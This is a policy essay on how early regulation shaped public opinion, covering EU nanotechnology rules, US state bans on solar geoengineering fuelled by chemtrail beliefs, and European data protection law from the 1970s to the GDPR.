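Around 2003 a conflict seemed likely. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler had imagined microscopic robots that would copy themselves until they turned everything on Earth into "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived this fear in 2000, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* brought it to a mass audience in 2002. Other worries had more scientific support. In 2003 Greenpeace warned that nanoparticles might enter living cells and collect in organs, and that nanotubes, tiny hollow fibres, might resemble asbestos. That year participants at a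 meeting in the European Parliament called for a moratorium, as did the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that monitors new technologies.

Jaspers points out that nanotechnology had much in common with GM crops. Both had uncertain risks, drew ethical objections to tampering with nature, had supporters who made extravagant promises, and were backed in part by large companies that already had many critics.

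In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society (the national science academy) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Their working group reported in July 2004, dismissing the idea of self-replicating robots and concentrating on nanoparticles, which the Royal Society's summary, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), calls one small area of the field. The group recommended treating nanoparticles "as if they were hazardous" and regulating them as new substances.

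Both sides found the result acceptable. A member of the group described it in Physics World as a welcome dose of common sense. Corporate Watch (2004), a British group critical of big companies, suspected that the science minister had commissioned the study to defuse a controversy, but concluded that the study vindicated the people who had raised concerns. The debate also moved from whether nanotechnology could end the world to its effects on lungs, skin and blood, which toxicologists could investigate.

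### Rules in small steps

The European Commission had a lot to lose from another dispute like the one over GM crops. It had raised its spending on nanotechnology research from about €45 million a year before 2002 to €1.3 billion for 2002 to 2006, and planned €3.5 billion for 2007 to 2013. In 2006 Janez Potočnik, the commissioner for research, argued that officials had to take public concerns into account even when they thought the concerns were unjustified, because neglected problems would come back with more force. *Nanotoxicology*, a 2005 scientific review, likewise urged open communication about risks and benefits to avoid the mistakes made with GM crops.

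The Commission promised "timely" regulation in 2004 and then spent several years on research into the risks. Between 2001 and 2012 it spent almost €19 million on ethical, legal and social projects, some of which helped campaign groups build expertise. In 2008 it published a code of conduct for researchers and concluded that existing laws largely covered the risks. The European Parliament disagreed and in 2009 demanded a new review and labels on consumer products.

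The EU never passed a single nanotechnology law. Instead, it added clauses to other laws as they came up for revision.

| Law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| EU cosmetics regulation, 2009 | Companies must notify the Commission of certain nanomaterials in their products and mark nano-ingredients on the label |
| EU food information regulation, 2011 | The word "nano" must follow the name of any engineered nanomaterial in the list of ingredients |
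| EU novel foods regulation, 2015 | Foods made of engineered nanomaterials need authorisation before sale |
| French Grenelle II Act, 2010 | Companies must report the nanoparticle substances they make, import or distribute, which the state records in a register |

Apart from the rule on novel foods, the nanotechnology rules mostly require companies to disclose information. They took few products off the market, so companies had little reason to fight them. Jaspers mentions a rumour that cosmetics firms accepted labels to avoid stricter approval before sale. Officials also rejected harsher proposals. When the Parliament's environment committee tried to ban foods made with nanotechnology until they had passed specific risk assessments, the Commission and the national governments refused.

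Jaspers gives three reasons why this approach worked. The EU had built up its own scientific agencies and committees since the 1990s, officials had learned from the dispute over crops, and the interests of industry and regulators largely overlapped. Many firms that used nanomaterials wanted precise rules to reassure their customers and protect themselves from sudden changes in the law. Jaspers calls his study exploratory and acknowledges that it is hard to prove that officials learned anything.

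The gradual approach weakened public legitimacy. Jaspers writes that adding clauses to one law after another made the process hard for a casual observer to follow. Campaign groups and companies were heard, but most citizens could hardly judge whether the procedure was fair because they did not know it was happening.

### What Europeans thought in 2020

The best evidence on public opinion comes from a survey for the EU's nanomaterials observatory, an information service run by the European Chemicals Agency. In *Understanding public perception of nanomaterials and their safety in the EU*, Tengler, Hamanová and colleagues (2020) surveyed 5,000 people online in February 2020, 1,000 each from Austria, Bulgaria, Finland, France and Poland, using quotas for age, gender, region, education and size of town. They excluded people over 60, which may have lowered the measured level of concern, since respondents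 over 50 were more worried than younger ones.

For each of 13 technologies and problems, respondents could answer that they were "concerned about possible negative impacts on my life", were not worried, did not care, or could not say. The table shows six of the 13. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Concerned | Not worried | Do not care | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
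| Plastic waste | 66 | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Pesticides | 61 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Food from GM crops | 60 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Artificial intelligence | 36 | 40 | 11 | 13 |
| Nanomaterials | 25 | 38 | 10 | 27 |
| Electronics and computers | 19 | 59 | 12 | 10 |

Chemistry World reported that 75 percent of respondents were worried about pesticides, plastic waste and GM organisms, but the survey's own figures are between 60 and 66 percent. The gap is large with either set of figures.

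Yet 87 percent thought they should be told, for example on the label, when a product they buy contains nanomaterials. The question allowed only yes or no and mentioned no cost, so a high figure was likely. Most people apparently want this information as a matter of course rather than out of fear, because 87 percent of the most enthusiastic respondents wanted to be told, compared with 91 percent of the most fearful.

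About a third of those who wanted a label suggested that it include some kind of warning. Germany had already objected in 2009 that shoppers might take the cosmetics label as a sign of danger.

### Had people simply not heard of it?

Concern may have been low only because few people knew what nanomaterials were. In the 2020 survey, 35 percent had heard nothing about them, 54 percent had heard a little and 11 percent had heard a lot. A larger share could not say how they felt about nanomaterials than about any of the other 12 subjects.

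Public attention had also faded. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) found that the share of Germans who knew nothing about nanotechnology rose from about 33 percent in 2007 to about 41 percent in 2012 (*Jahresbericht 2012*, its annual report). Resch, Scheper and colleagues report in *Evaluation of how public risk perception evolved* (2023) that Google searches for nanotechnology have fallen steadily since the mid-2000s and that campaign groups have moved on to other issues. Jaspers adds that in the 2000s environmental groups were busy with GM crops and the EU's new chemicals law and had little money or staff left for nanotechnology.

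Ignorance does not fully explain the low concern about nanomaterials. Among respondents who gave an opinion, about a third were concerned about them, compared with about two-thirds for food from GM crops. Concern was also fairly low among people who had heard a lot about nanomaterials, of whom 30 percent were concerned and 57 percent were not. Among those who had heard nothing, 21 percent were concerned and 23 percent were not. Greater awareness seems to raise the share of people who are concerned, but to raise the share who are unconcerned by more. However, people who had heard a lot were also more often men and managers, who may be more comfortable with new technology anyway.

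An experiment within the survey shows how easily a few sentences about danger could change opinions, even alongside a paragraph about benefits. Tengler and colleagues gave half the respondents a neutral description of nanomaterials. The other half read about benefits, such as better medicines, and about risks, such as a possible link to cancer. Respondents then judged 16 uses. For every use, the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits was higher in the second group, by between 9 and 15 percentage points. For sunscreen, it was 50 percent, against 36 percent in the neutral group.

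The lack of public opposition to the rules also does not mean that people were satisfied with them. In 2022 Resch and colleagues, together with two other EU research projects, asked 28 researchers, officials, consultants and company representatives whether they were satisfied with how Europe assessed, managed and regulated the risks of engineered nanomaterials. Nineteen said no and eight said yes. The sample is tiny, but these people followed the subject closely.

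### The Magic Nano recall

Between 27 and 30 March 2006, people in Germany made 97 reports of breathing problems after using Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and ceramic surfaces, and some had fluid in their lungs (BfR's *Cause of intoxications with nano spray not yet fully elucidated* (2006)). Authorities and distributors withdrew the cans within days, and no new incidents were reported after 30 March.

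This looked like the first demonstrated harm from a nanotechnology product. In *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006), ETC Group repeated its 2003 demand for a moratorium and asked for a recall of consumer products containing engineered nanoparticles. On 12 April, BfR still could not rule out that nanoparticles had contributed, partly because the distributors did not know their product's full formula.

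Six weeks later BfR announced that the sprays contained no nanoparticles. According to BfR's *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006), "nano" referred to the very thin film that the spray left. The same liquid had been on sale for years in a pump bottle without reports of illness. Suspicion fell on the pressurised can because its much finer droplets could travel deep into the lungs.

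Later that year, consumers consulted by BfR wanted clear definitions, standards and far more research before companies put nanotechnology into more products (CosmeticsDesign's *Nanotechnology risks need more study, German survey finds* (2006)). But in a 2007 BfR survey, two-thirds of respondents expected more benefits than risks and favoured further development, even though the share who had heard of nanotechnology had risen from 15 percent in 2004 to 52 percent. The recall may still have made attitudes less favourable, since the published results include no comparable measure from just before it.

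Nanomaterial rules could not have caused this calm, because the first was still three years away. In April 2006, as the ETC Group complained, no government regulated the nanoscale version of a substance it had already approved in a larger form. Germany relied on its ordinary product safety law, its poison centres and a quick investigation that cleared nanotechnology. The episode suggests that a technology can survive a scare if a competent authority soon finds another cause. It does not show how the public would have reacted if nanoparticles had injured a hundred people.

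### Countries with fewer rules

The United States had few rules specific to nanotechnology. Schmidt (2009), in *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research*, reports that Canada and California had only recently taken the "unprecedented step" of making companies disclose information about nanomaterials. By then products containing them, from sunscreen to tennis racquets, were already on sale in the United States, and there had been no American fight over nanotechnology comparable to Europe's over genetically modified crops. Early rules may therefore not explain why Europe saw so little conflict over nanotechnology. Americans did have some concerns, however. *Comparative analysis of the labelling of nanotechnologies across four stakeholder groups* describes a study in which most American participants wanted labels and were concerned about regulation, but thought they would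 have little influence over it.

The American case weakens the argument that rules were necessary for calm, but it does not disprove it. Americans had accepted GM crops with far less resistance than Europeans, so they might have stayed quiet about nanotechnology under almost any rules. Europe had just been through a fight over food, so a conflict over nanotechnology was more likely there.

France is a difficult case for supporters of early rules. It was the first EU country to set up a register, but it also saw some of the loudest protests. In 2009 and 2010, opponents disrupted public debates about nanotechnology, and the commission in charge had to cancel some of them. In the 2020 survey, French respondents were the least likely of the five nationalities to have heard of nanomaterials. The register evidently did little to inform the public, and the debates gave opponents an opportunity to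 protest. But France may have held the debates because it already had active opponents.

Europe regulated both nanotechnology and GM crops early, but only GM crops caused a fight. The two cases disprove the claims that early rules always provoke conflict and that they always prevent it, but they are too few to show what made the difference, because the technologies differed in too many other ways. GM crops arrived in Europe in the year of the mad cow disease crisis, one American company came to stand for the whole industry, and campaign groups had time to work on them.

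Nanotechnology may have stayed uncontroversial mainly because few Europeans thought they were eating it. Jaspers argues that nanotechnology and GM crops were too similar for their differences to explain the outcome, but people eat GM crops, whereas they mostly encounter nanomaterials in other products. In the 2007 German survey, most respondents opposed nanotechnology in food (FoodNavigator's *Consumers against nanotech in food, says BfR* (2007)). In the 2020 survey, 55 percent would have bought electronics containing nanomaterials without any concern, compared with 20 percent for food.

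Nanotechnology could still become controversial. *Nano is big! Facts and myths about nanoparticulate UV filters*, a 2022 German review, argues that headlines about "Nanoangst" and "the new asbestos" have already made consumers suspicious of sunscreens, although BfR's analysis of 591 newspaper articles published since 2007 found mostly favourable coverage (*Unknown key technology*). Resch and colleagues expect that a real crisis would spread widely, because most people do not realise that they already use nanomaterials. Officials could at least point to the word "nano" in ingredient lists, whereas GM soya had no such labels when it first arrived.

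## What happens when a technology is banned before it is used?

Europe's nanotechnology rules left most products on the market, but three American states banned solar geoengineering before anyone had used it. Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification, would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. In the best-known version, aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius for roughly two years. Another version would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them brighter.

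Nobody is doing geoengineering at scale. According to Legal Planet's *The politics of geoengineering are getting stranger* (2025), between two and a dozen major players could probably do it after a decade or so of development. Most research so far has taken place on computers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* cites a tally of 14 outdoor experiments between 2008 and 2028, three of them completed. The possible harms, such as shifts in rainfall or rapid warming if a long-running programme suddenly stopped, are therefore speculative.

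### Three bans and 133 bills

In 2024 Tennessee became the first state to ban releasing chemicals into the atmosphere for the "express purpose" of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. In Florida a violation is a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and, for most offenders, a fine of up to $100,000 (Florida Senate, *2025 Summary of Legislation Passed*). The law also requires public airports to report monthly on any aircraft equipped for weather modification, and ends the state environment agency's authority to study it. The bill passed the state Senate 28 to 9 and the House 82 to 28.

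Other legislatures have been less willing to pass bans. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, count 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 that aimed to prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. *Proposals to ban solar geoengineering in the US* (2026), a map by the specialist non-profit SRM360, shows proposals in 37 states, although the tracker behind it also includes bills that would only require disclosure (SRM360's *US proposals to ban solar geoengineering*). Both sources report outright bans in three states.

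Much of the pressure for geoengineering bans comes from people who believe in "chemtrails", the false idea that the white streaks behind aircraft are chemicals that someone is secretly spraying. The streaks are contrails, which form when water vapour in engine exhaust freezes. AFP reported that witnesses cited chemtrails when Tennessee considered its ban. *Conspiracy theories fuel state efforts to ban geoengineering* (Harvey, 2025) found far-right and anti-vaccine groups among those pushing for bans. *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* (Serrano) notes that Tennessee's law says the federal government may be conducting geoengineering experiments. The Environmental Protection Agency says that the federal government does no geoengineering.

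The belief that the government is secretly spraying harmful chemicals predates the bans. In a 2010 survey in the United States, Canada and Britain, 2.6 percent thought it completely true and 14 percent partly true. By 2016, 9 percent of Americans thought it completely true. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,076 Americans in which 10 percent thought it completely true, 10 percent thought it somewhat true and 39 percent were unsure. The questions and samples differed, but the share of firm believers seems to have grown well before any state passed a ban. Hester and Segall add that some legislators have a more reasonable worry, that companies or governments might alter the weather without anyone's consent.

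So far, bans have passed only where almost nobody had to give anything up. The three states with bans are fairly wet and did not use cloud seeding, an 80-year-old technique that adds particles such as silver iodide to clouds to produce more rain or snow in one area. Many of the state bills would also prohibit cloud seeding, and they have stalled in Utah, Wyoming and Texas, which use it (SRM360's *Do New Reports Signal a Shift in US Conservatives' Approach to SRM?*). Similarly, the Swiss ban on genetically modified crops did not require any farmer to stop growing anything. It is hard to tell whether the state bans have public legitimacy, because obeying them has required almost no sacrifice so far. Some people find them absurd. Segall's *Misguided Proposals to Ban Geoengineering in US States Lose Steam* quotes a Louisiana legislator who objected to spending time on "things that I don't see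 and that aren't real".

### Florida's 20,000 reports

Florida is the best test of whether a ban settles people's fears, because its law invites the public to report violations. Senator Ileana Garcia, who sponsored the bill, said its purpose was "to separate fact from fiction" (Florida Politics' *Gov. DeSantis signs controversial chemtrails legislation*). Presumably officials would investigate the reported sightings, find nothing and dispel the rumours.

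Florida had required a licence for weather modification since 1957, before it banned the practice, and its environment agency told PolitiFact that nobody had ever applied for one (Tuquero 2025, *Florida's attorney general said state is 'under attack' from weather modification*). After the ban, every public airport in the state answered "No" to every question in its October and November reports, according to News 6's *Where the chemtrails aren't* (2025). By early March 2026 the agency had received more than 20,000 reports from the public but had found no evidence of a violation (Ritchie 2026, *Florida gets over 20,000 weather modification claims*). It said many people had mistaken clouds or contrails for weather modification.

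Yet the reports became more frequent. Mulligan and Prator write in *Florida airports told to comply with weather modification ban. Have they?* that the agency had received about 6,500 by early October 2025, or about 70 a day since the online form opened on 1 July. Over the next five months it received about 90 a day. The season may explain some of the increase, since contrails are easier to see in some weather, as a meteorologist told the Jacksonville broadcaster WOKV. Mulligan and Prator also report that in December one person complained to the state about trails over Broward County, writing, "I thought we had laws against spraying the skies."

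That complaint suggests why this ban was unlikely to reassure people who believe in chemtrails. Contrails have nothing to do with geoengineering, so they kept appearing after the ban, and anyone who thought they were chemicals could now also think they were illegal.

Florida's officials also contradicted one another. While the environment agency blamed contrails, the state ran a website called StopChemtrails.com. In July 2025 the attorney general, James Uthmeier, wrote to airports that Floridians' health was "under attack" from particles sprayed into the air. He also suggested that cloud seeding might have contributed to that month's deadly floods in Texas, a possibility meteorologists ruled out.

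The law may have made Floridians more afraid. The Federation of American Scientists, which opposes the bans, argues that laws based on misinformation make the misinformation more visible and credible. An increase in fear would also fit the mobile phone experiments, in which reading about official precautions made some people slightly more worried.

But the reports are weak evidence of rising fear. The law created the form, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and the agency did not answer when PolitiFact asked whether it had received such reports before. The total counts submissions rather than people, and some people may have sent dozens. Even if every report came from a different person, fewer than one Floridian in a thousand would have filed one. News coverage and the attorney general's letter probably prompted some of the reports. Anyone the ban reassured had no reason to file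 a report, so the count leaves them out.

Measuring the ban's effect on fear would take surveys before and after it, with a comparison state, as in the Vermont study of food labels. Nobody seems to have done this. The reports support only the conclusion that the ban did not satisfy the people who were already watching the sky.

Richard Lind, an aerospace engineer at the University of Florida, told PolitiFact that the law was potentially "getting ahead of a future issue". This is the usual argument for an early rule, and a company could try to release particles over Florida one day. But Florida already had an early rule, a licensing system that the new law repealed. Licensing lets a state refuse dangerous projects and attach conditions to harmless ones. Hester and Segall, who want states to issue permits, argue that a state with a flat ban gives up the power to demand monitoring and disclosure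 from the people whose work most needs watching.

### How many people want a ban?

The state bans may be closer to American opinion than their critics suggest. When Buck and colleagues asked people about further scientific research into solar geoengineering, 33 percent supported it and 44 percent opposed it, including 27 percent who strongly opposed it. Sixty-two percent of Republicans were opposed, compared with 26 percent of Democrats, and Republicans control the legislatures of all three states with bans. Hester and Segall write that Americans reject sweeping bans on research, citing the many bills that failed, but a bill can also fail because legislators are busy or because farmers want cloud seeding.

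About 58 percent of respondents had never heard of the technology, so many were reacting to the short description they had just read. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this description mentioned several risks and may have lowered support. Earlier surveys found far more support, including 72 percent in favour of research in the 2010 survey, but Buck and colleagues warn against concluding that support has simply fallen. People who oppose research may also not want researchers imprisoned for it.

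Baum's *Global Surveys Challenge Assumptions on Public Opinion of SRM* summarises an Aarhus University survey of 30,284 people in 30 countries, along with focus groups in 22. About a third of respondents supported an international ban, the lowest support for any policy in the survey, while 57 percent supported small-scale field trials. Sixty-two percent of respondents in middle-income countries supported eventually using particles in the stratosphere, compared with 40 percent in high-income countries. Baum suggests that people in the Global South were more hopeful about the technology but also more worried that it would burden poor countries or replace cuts in emissions.

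Baum and two co-authors conclude that experts have overestimated public support for a global ban. SRM360, which published the article, aims to inform debate rather than promote the technology, but it exists because of the field and has an interest in keeping the question open. The surveys had European Union funding. The conclusion rebuts the claim that most people want a ban, but a third of the public is still a large minority, and far larger than the share of Americans who wanted to ban human enhancement technologies, although the two surveys' questions differed.

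The Aarhus team also surveyed people in Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released test balloons in Mexico without authorisation and the Mexican government announced restrictions in response. Mexicans nevertheless supported developing and using the technology more than Britons or Americans did, and were more willing to see it tested in Mexico than in the United Kingdom. They considered national regulation and oversight very important, but few wanted an international ban. The government's reaction therefore poorly reflected Mexicans' views of the technology, though it may have matched the public's wish for oversight.

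The Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification*, a review of surveys, reports that Europeans are generally not against research on the technology if trusted scientists carry it out openly, and that most prefer independent review and agreed rules to moratoria. The preference for rules comes from a 2017 study in which people deliberated about the subject, so it may not hold for people who have given it no thought. About three-quarters of Austrians and two-thirds of Britons had never heard of putting particles in the stratosphere to reflect sunlight.

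The most detailed evidence of what people think after learning more comes from the United Kingdom. The Natural Environment Research Council, a public funder of science, ran a public dialogue in which 52 people attended four workshops and questioned 19 experts, with results published in 2026 (SRM360's *UK Public Dialogue Finds Support for SRM Research, With Reservations*). Most arrived sceptical and came to see the research as serious. Many strongly supported computer modelling but were much warier of outdoor experiments and of using the technology, partly because they doubted that countries could govern it together. Some stayed opposed. The council itself funds modelling projects, and 52 people cannot represent a country, although they heard far more about the subject than survey respondents do.

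| Evidence | Research | Outdoor tests or use | Ban or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck and colleagues, 3,076 Americans | 33 percent for, 44 percent against | Not measured separately | Universities the preferred researchers |
| Aarhus surveys, 30 countries | National funding favoured by 61 percent in the Global South, 45 percent in the Global North | 57 percent for small trials | About a third for an international ban |
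| Aarhus survey, Mexico, UK and US | Most support in Mexico | Mexicans more open to activities at home than in the UK | National oversight important in Mexico; little support for a ban |
| Review of European surveys | Support with conditions | Outdoor tests more sensitive than modelling | Review and agreed rules preferred to moratoria |
| UK public dialogue, 52 people | Strong support for modelling | Wary | Openness, accountability and global coordination |

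None of the surveys cited here found majority support for banning the technology, but none measured opinion in Tennessee, Florida or Louisiana. Opinion also seems to depend on how much people have heard about the technology and in what setting. Buck and colleagues found that people who believed in chemtrails were less likely to support research. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes a group, The GeoFight, that is trying to reach more Americans and is using lawsuits, donations and social media to influence the debate.

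### Experiments that stopped for want of rules

People have also objected to research when there was no rule. In 2014 Harvard researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate, less material than a typical plane flight emits. Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. In 2021 the team planned a flight in northern Sweden to test the equipment, not to run the experiment. Leaders of the Sami, the region's Indigenous people, objected strongly, and the team called off the flight after the committee gave its advice. Harvard cancelled the project in March 2024.

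In Alameda, California, a University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, an old aircraft carrier. The organisers had checked that this was legal but did not consult the public until the experiment had begun and was in the news. The city council paused the work and then stopped it in 2024, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. The Federation of American Scientists says the council objected to learning of the experiment so late, not to the idea itself.

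Talati (2025) concludes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that researchers need agreed rules and early consultation. Talati sat on the SCoPEx committee, which found it immensely difficult to oversee experiments case by case. An early rule might have helped in Alameda by giving the council a say at the start. It is less clear that one would have saved SCoPEx, which had a committee and published its plans. Some opponents think nobody should deliberately alter the sky, and consulting them would probably not change their minds.

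Openness can even be a disadvantage. A British government agency that funds outdoor experiments under an independent oversight committee has faced criticism from prominent scientists and formal requests for its records. Talati, who also sits on that committee, contrasts it with Stardust, a start-up that raised $60 million to develop a secret particle and attracted little public attention until recently. A ban in one state does not stop a company from working elsewhere, and it may encourage researchers to say less about their work.

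The Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska has tried a different kind of early rule. In the summer of 2026, a cloud-seeding company surprised residents of Homer, a town in the borough, by running tests there. On 20 October, the borough's assembly passed a law that requires anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get a permit or face a fine (Federation of American Scientists, *Climate Permitting Works*, 2026). Segall, who wrote that article and co-wrote the paper on permits, calls the law a model for the world. He adds that Americans prefer research under strict oversight to a ban by eight to one, but his evidence is an Instagram video. The law is also too new for anyone to know whether residents will trust the permits.

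### Kilograms and coal plants

Critics also call the bans inconsistent because far larger releases of the same kind remain legal. Power stations emit sulphur dioxide, one of the substances scientists have considered putting in the stratosphere, every day. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided* (2024), a single coal plant can emit more than 40,000 tons a year, while some proposed stratospheric experiments would release a few kilograms. The plant's emissions would be roughly ten million times larger. Daniele Visioni, the climate scientist who wrote the article, studies solar geoengineering and wants more research on it.

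Sulphur pollution from ships is a closer parallel because it brightens clouds over the ocean, as one kind of solar geoengineering would do on purpose. This pollution cooled the planet for decades without public consent. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, introduced rules that cut those emissions by more than 80 percent. The air became cleaner, but research suggests that the change also exposed some warming that the pollution had been hiding.

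The bans in Tennessee and Florida depend on the purpose of a release, so they don't cover a utility that emits thousands of tons of sulphur to generate electricity. But a scientist who releases a kilogram to learn how it reflects sunlight could go to prison in Florida. Visioni objects that this puts the strictest limits on people whose aim is knowledge.

There are still good reasons to regulate by purpose. An experiment of a few kilograms does no physical harm, but it may lead to a programme meant to change the climate for everyone, whereas nobody plans to expand a coal plant for that reason. Other laws already limit what power stations emit. Particles also stay in the stratosphere for a year or more, while pollution lower down usually washes out within days or weeks. These points justify treating a global cooling programme differently from a power station, but they hardly justify a felony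 charge for releasing a kilogram. They also don't address the worries of people who wrote to Florida's environment agency, many of whom are concerned about what aircraft put into the air. Buck and colleagues see such beliefs as a distorted form of ordinary environmental concern about industry and pollution. The ban does nothing about that concern, because jet exhaust remains legal in Florida.

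## How did data protection law fare once it reached daily life?

The state bans on solar geoengineering have burdened almost nobody. Data protection law, which limits what governments and companies may do with information about people, also began mostly as a response to harms that people foresaw. But it now affects every European who opens a website, so it is a better test of how people respond to an early rule they have to live with.

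### Fear of the central data bank

In the 1960s European governments were expanding their welfare states, which needed a great deal of information about citizens, and computers were starting to process it. *The Emergence of Data Protection Law* (2019), a chapter of a legal history, describes public alarm at plans for central population data banks, identity numbers that would make files easy to link, and the censuses due around 1970. Critics feared that the state would compile "crib-to-grave dossiers" and might one day use them against citizens.

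The German state of Hesse passed one of the first data protection laws in October 1970. A year earlier, it had authorised a single computer system for state and local data, which planners hoped would replace intuitive political decisions with rational ones. According to *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019), critics worried that knowing more would give the government an advantage over parliament, and that citizens would lose their privacy. The City of Wiesbaden explains that a commissioner elected by the state parliament oversaw the law and at first supervised only public bodies. In its report for 1975, the commissioner's office (LfD Hessen, 1976) said its task over the first five years had been to build awareness of data protection and make officials understand that it bound them as much as their older rules did.

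Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) traces it partly to an uproar over the census of October 1970. The questions were much like those of 1960 and 1965, but newspapers now warned of a state like the one in George Orwell's *1984*. Statistics Sweden, which ran the census, surveyed the public soon afterwards. Seventy-one percent thought the census had been useful, 35 percent saw a risk that the information would leak, and only 13 percent had felt uneasy about giving any of it. The agency had an interest in a reassuring result, but the figures suggest that many people can see a danger without being much troubled by it.

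There was already some evidence of the danger. A Swedish company had copied a local housing authority's public records, put them on a computer and offered them for sale. A member of parliament raised the matter in 1967. Nobody had traced an injury to the sale, but applicants had given the authority this information in good faith and had not expected it to be sold.

In 1972 the Swedish parliament refused to fund a central register of persons until a data law was ready, which amounted to a moratorium. The Data Act then required anyone setting up a computer register of personal data to get permission from a new Data Inspection Board. Ilshammar sees the law as a compromise that gave critics a supervisory board and let government agencies keep using and expanding their registers. The law required almost no effort from ordinary Swedes, who had nothing to fill in or agree to.

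### The census that Germans refused

West Germany also had data protection laws by the end of the 1970s, but few people outside government and universities knew about them. In *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted*, Frohman (2012) describes how little the laws reassured the public. Parliament approved a new census without controversy in March 1982, but a nationwide boycott movement sprang up in January and February 1983.

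The new government treated the boycott largely as a matter for the police, but opposition went well beyond radicals. In a survey for the interior ministry that autumn, 45 percent disagreed that everyone should complete the census form, as did 31 percent of the governing conservatives' supporters. Half the respondents opposed the census because they feared officials would misuse their information. The question about completing the form comes closer to measuring legitimacy than most in this field, because it concerns a duty that parliament had imposed. But the constitutional court had suspended the census before the survey, which may have made refusal seem more respectable.

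Some opponents had a demonstrated harm in mind. Two German historians argued at the time that the Nazis had relied heavily on population data for their racial policies, though later researchers have questioned how useful the census could have been. Frohman thinks that computers and databases did more than the Nazi past to cause the protests. On his account, memories of dictatorship mattered because the new technology seemed to give any government the means to repeat it.

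In its final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's protection of dignity and personality. The right lets people decide, in principle, whether to disclose their personal data and how others use it. The state can limit it only for an overriding public interest, under a clear and proportionate law with safeguards.

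The judges ruled without waiting for evidence that any official had misused a census form. They reasoned that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them may change their behaviour, for example by staying away from a political meeting because they expect someone to record their attendance. On this reasoning, the harm begins when people believe the state may be watching them, even if no official ever opens the file. This harm also affects everyone, because a democracy depends on citizens who feel free to take part. Deutschlandmuseum's *Stop the census! Badge* quotes the court's standard that citizens must be able to "know who knows what about them, when and on what occasion".

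This is a strong answer to the objection that an early rule has no victims to protect, but it could justify too much. If fear of surveillance is itself a harm, a rumour could justify a law. The court acknowledged that misconceptions about the census may have caused part of the public's concern, and that the authorities had been slow to see that they needed to inform people. It ruled fairly narrowly, allowing the census questions to stay with extra safeguards but barring officials from using the answers to correct the civil registers or passing individual records to other authorities and municipalities.

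The dispute continued after the ruling. The government drafted a new law to meet the court's conditions but kept disparaging the protesters' concerns. Before the rescheduled census of May 1987, the Green party called for another boycott, and critics covered the government's posters with stickers saying that only sheep let themselves be counted (Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time*). The second boycott had less support but was more bitter, and lasted a year. In 2011 Germany held a census without major disruption. The court's ruling may have helped, but so may a generation's experience with computers.

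### Forms, rights and banners

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since May 2018. It requires anyone who handles personal data in the course of business or public work, from Google to a village dentist, to have a legal basis such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest". People can ask to see their data and, in many cases, have it deleted. By 2018 some harms had already occurred. Two months before the rules took effect, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users for political campaigning.

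In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2019, *The General Data Protection Regulation*, 67 percent of Europeans had heard of the GDPR and 36 percent said they knew what it was. Five years later the European Commission put these shares at 72 and 40 percent. This awareness is unusually high for a regulation, and the German data protection laws of the 1970s were far more obscure.

But people did not feel more in control of their data, which was the main thing the GDPR promised them. Eurobarometer surveyed people who provide personal information online about how much control they have over it. In 2015, before the GDPR, 15 percent said complete control, 50 percent partial control and 31 percent none. In 2019 the figures were 14, 51 and 30 percent. However, the second survey took place less than a year after the rules took effect, and the law may have prevented a decline.

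Europeans use the law. In its *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the Commission counted more than 100,000 complaints a year to the data protection authorities, or about one for every 4,500 residents. People who complain must think the law is worth using, but they are also reporting that someone broke it.

For most people, the law's most visible effect is the cookie banner, which asks website visitors for permission to store small files on their devices, often to track them for advertising. The requirement to ask comes from an older law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, which the EU tightened in 2009. The GDPR raised the standard for valid consent, and banners multiplied. Many people blame the GDPR for them, though it is only partly responsible.

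Consent banners often fail to offer the choice the law intended. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined banners from the five most common suppliers on the 10,000 most popular British websites. Only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements the researchers drew from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the refusal button off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment was small, but the size of the effect explains why companies would design banners this way.

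In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. They estimated that fewer than one visitor in a thousand would actively agree to tracking by outside companies if every option were off by default, as the GDPR requires. So clicking "accept" is poor evidence that people do not care about privacy, though leaving boxes unticked does not prove that they care deeply, since most people leave any default alone.

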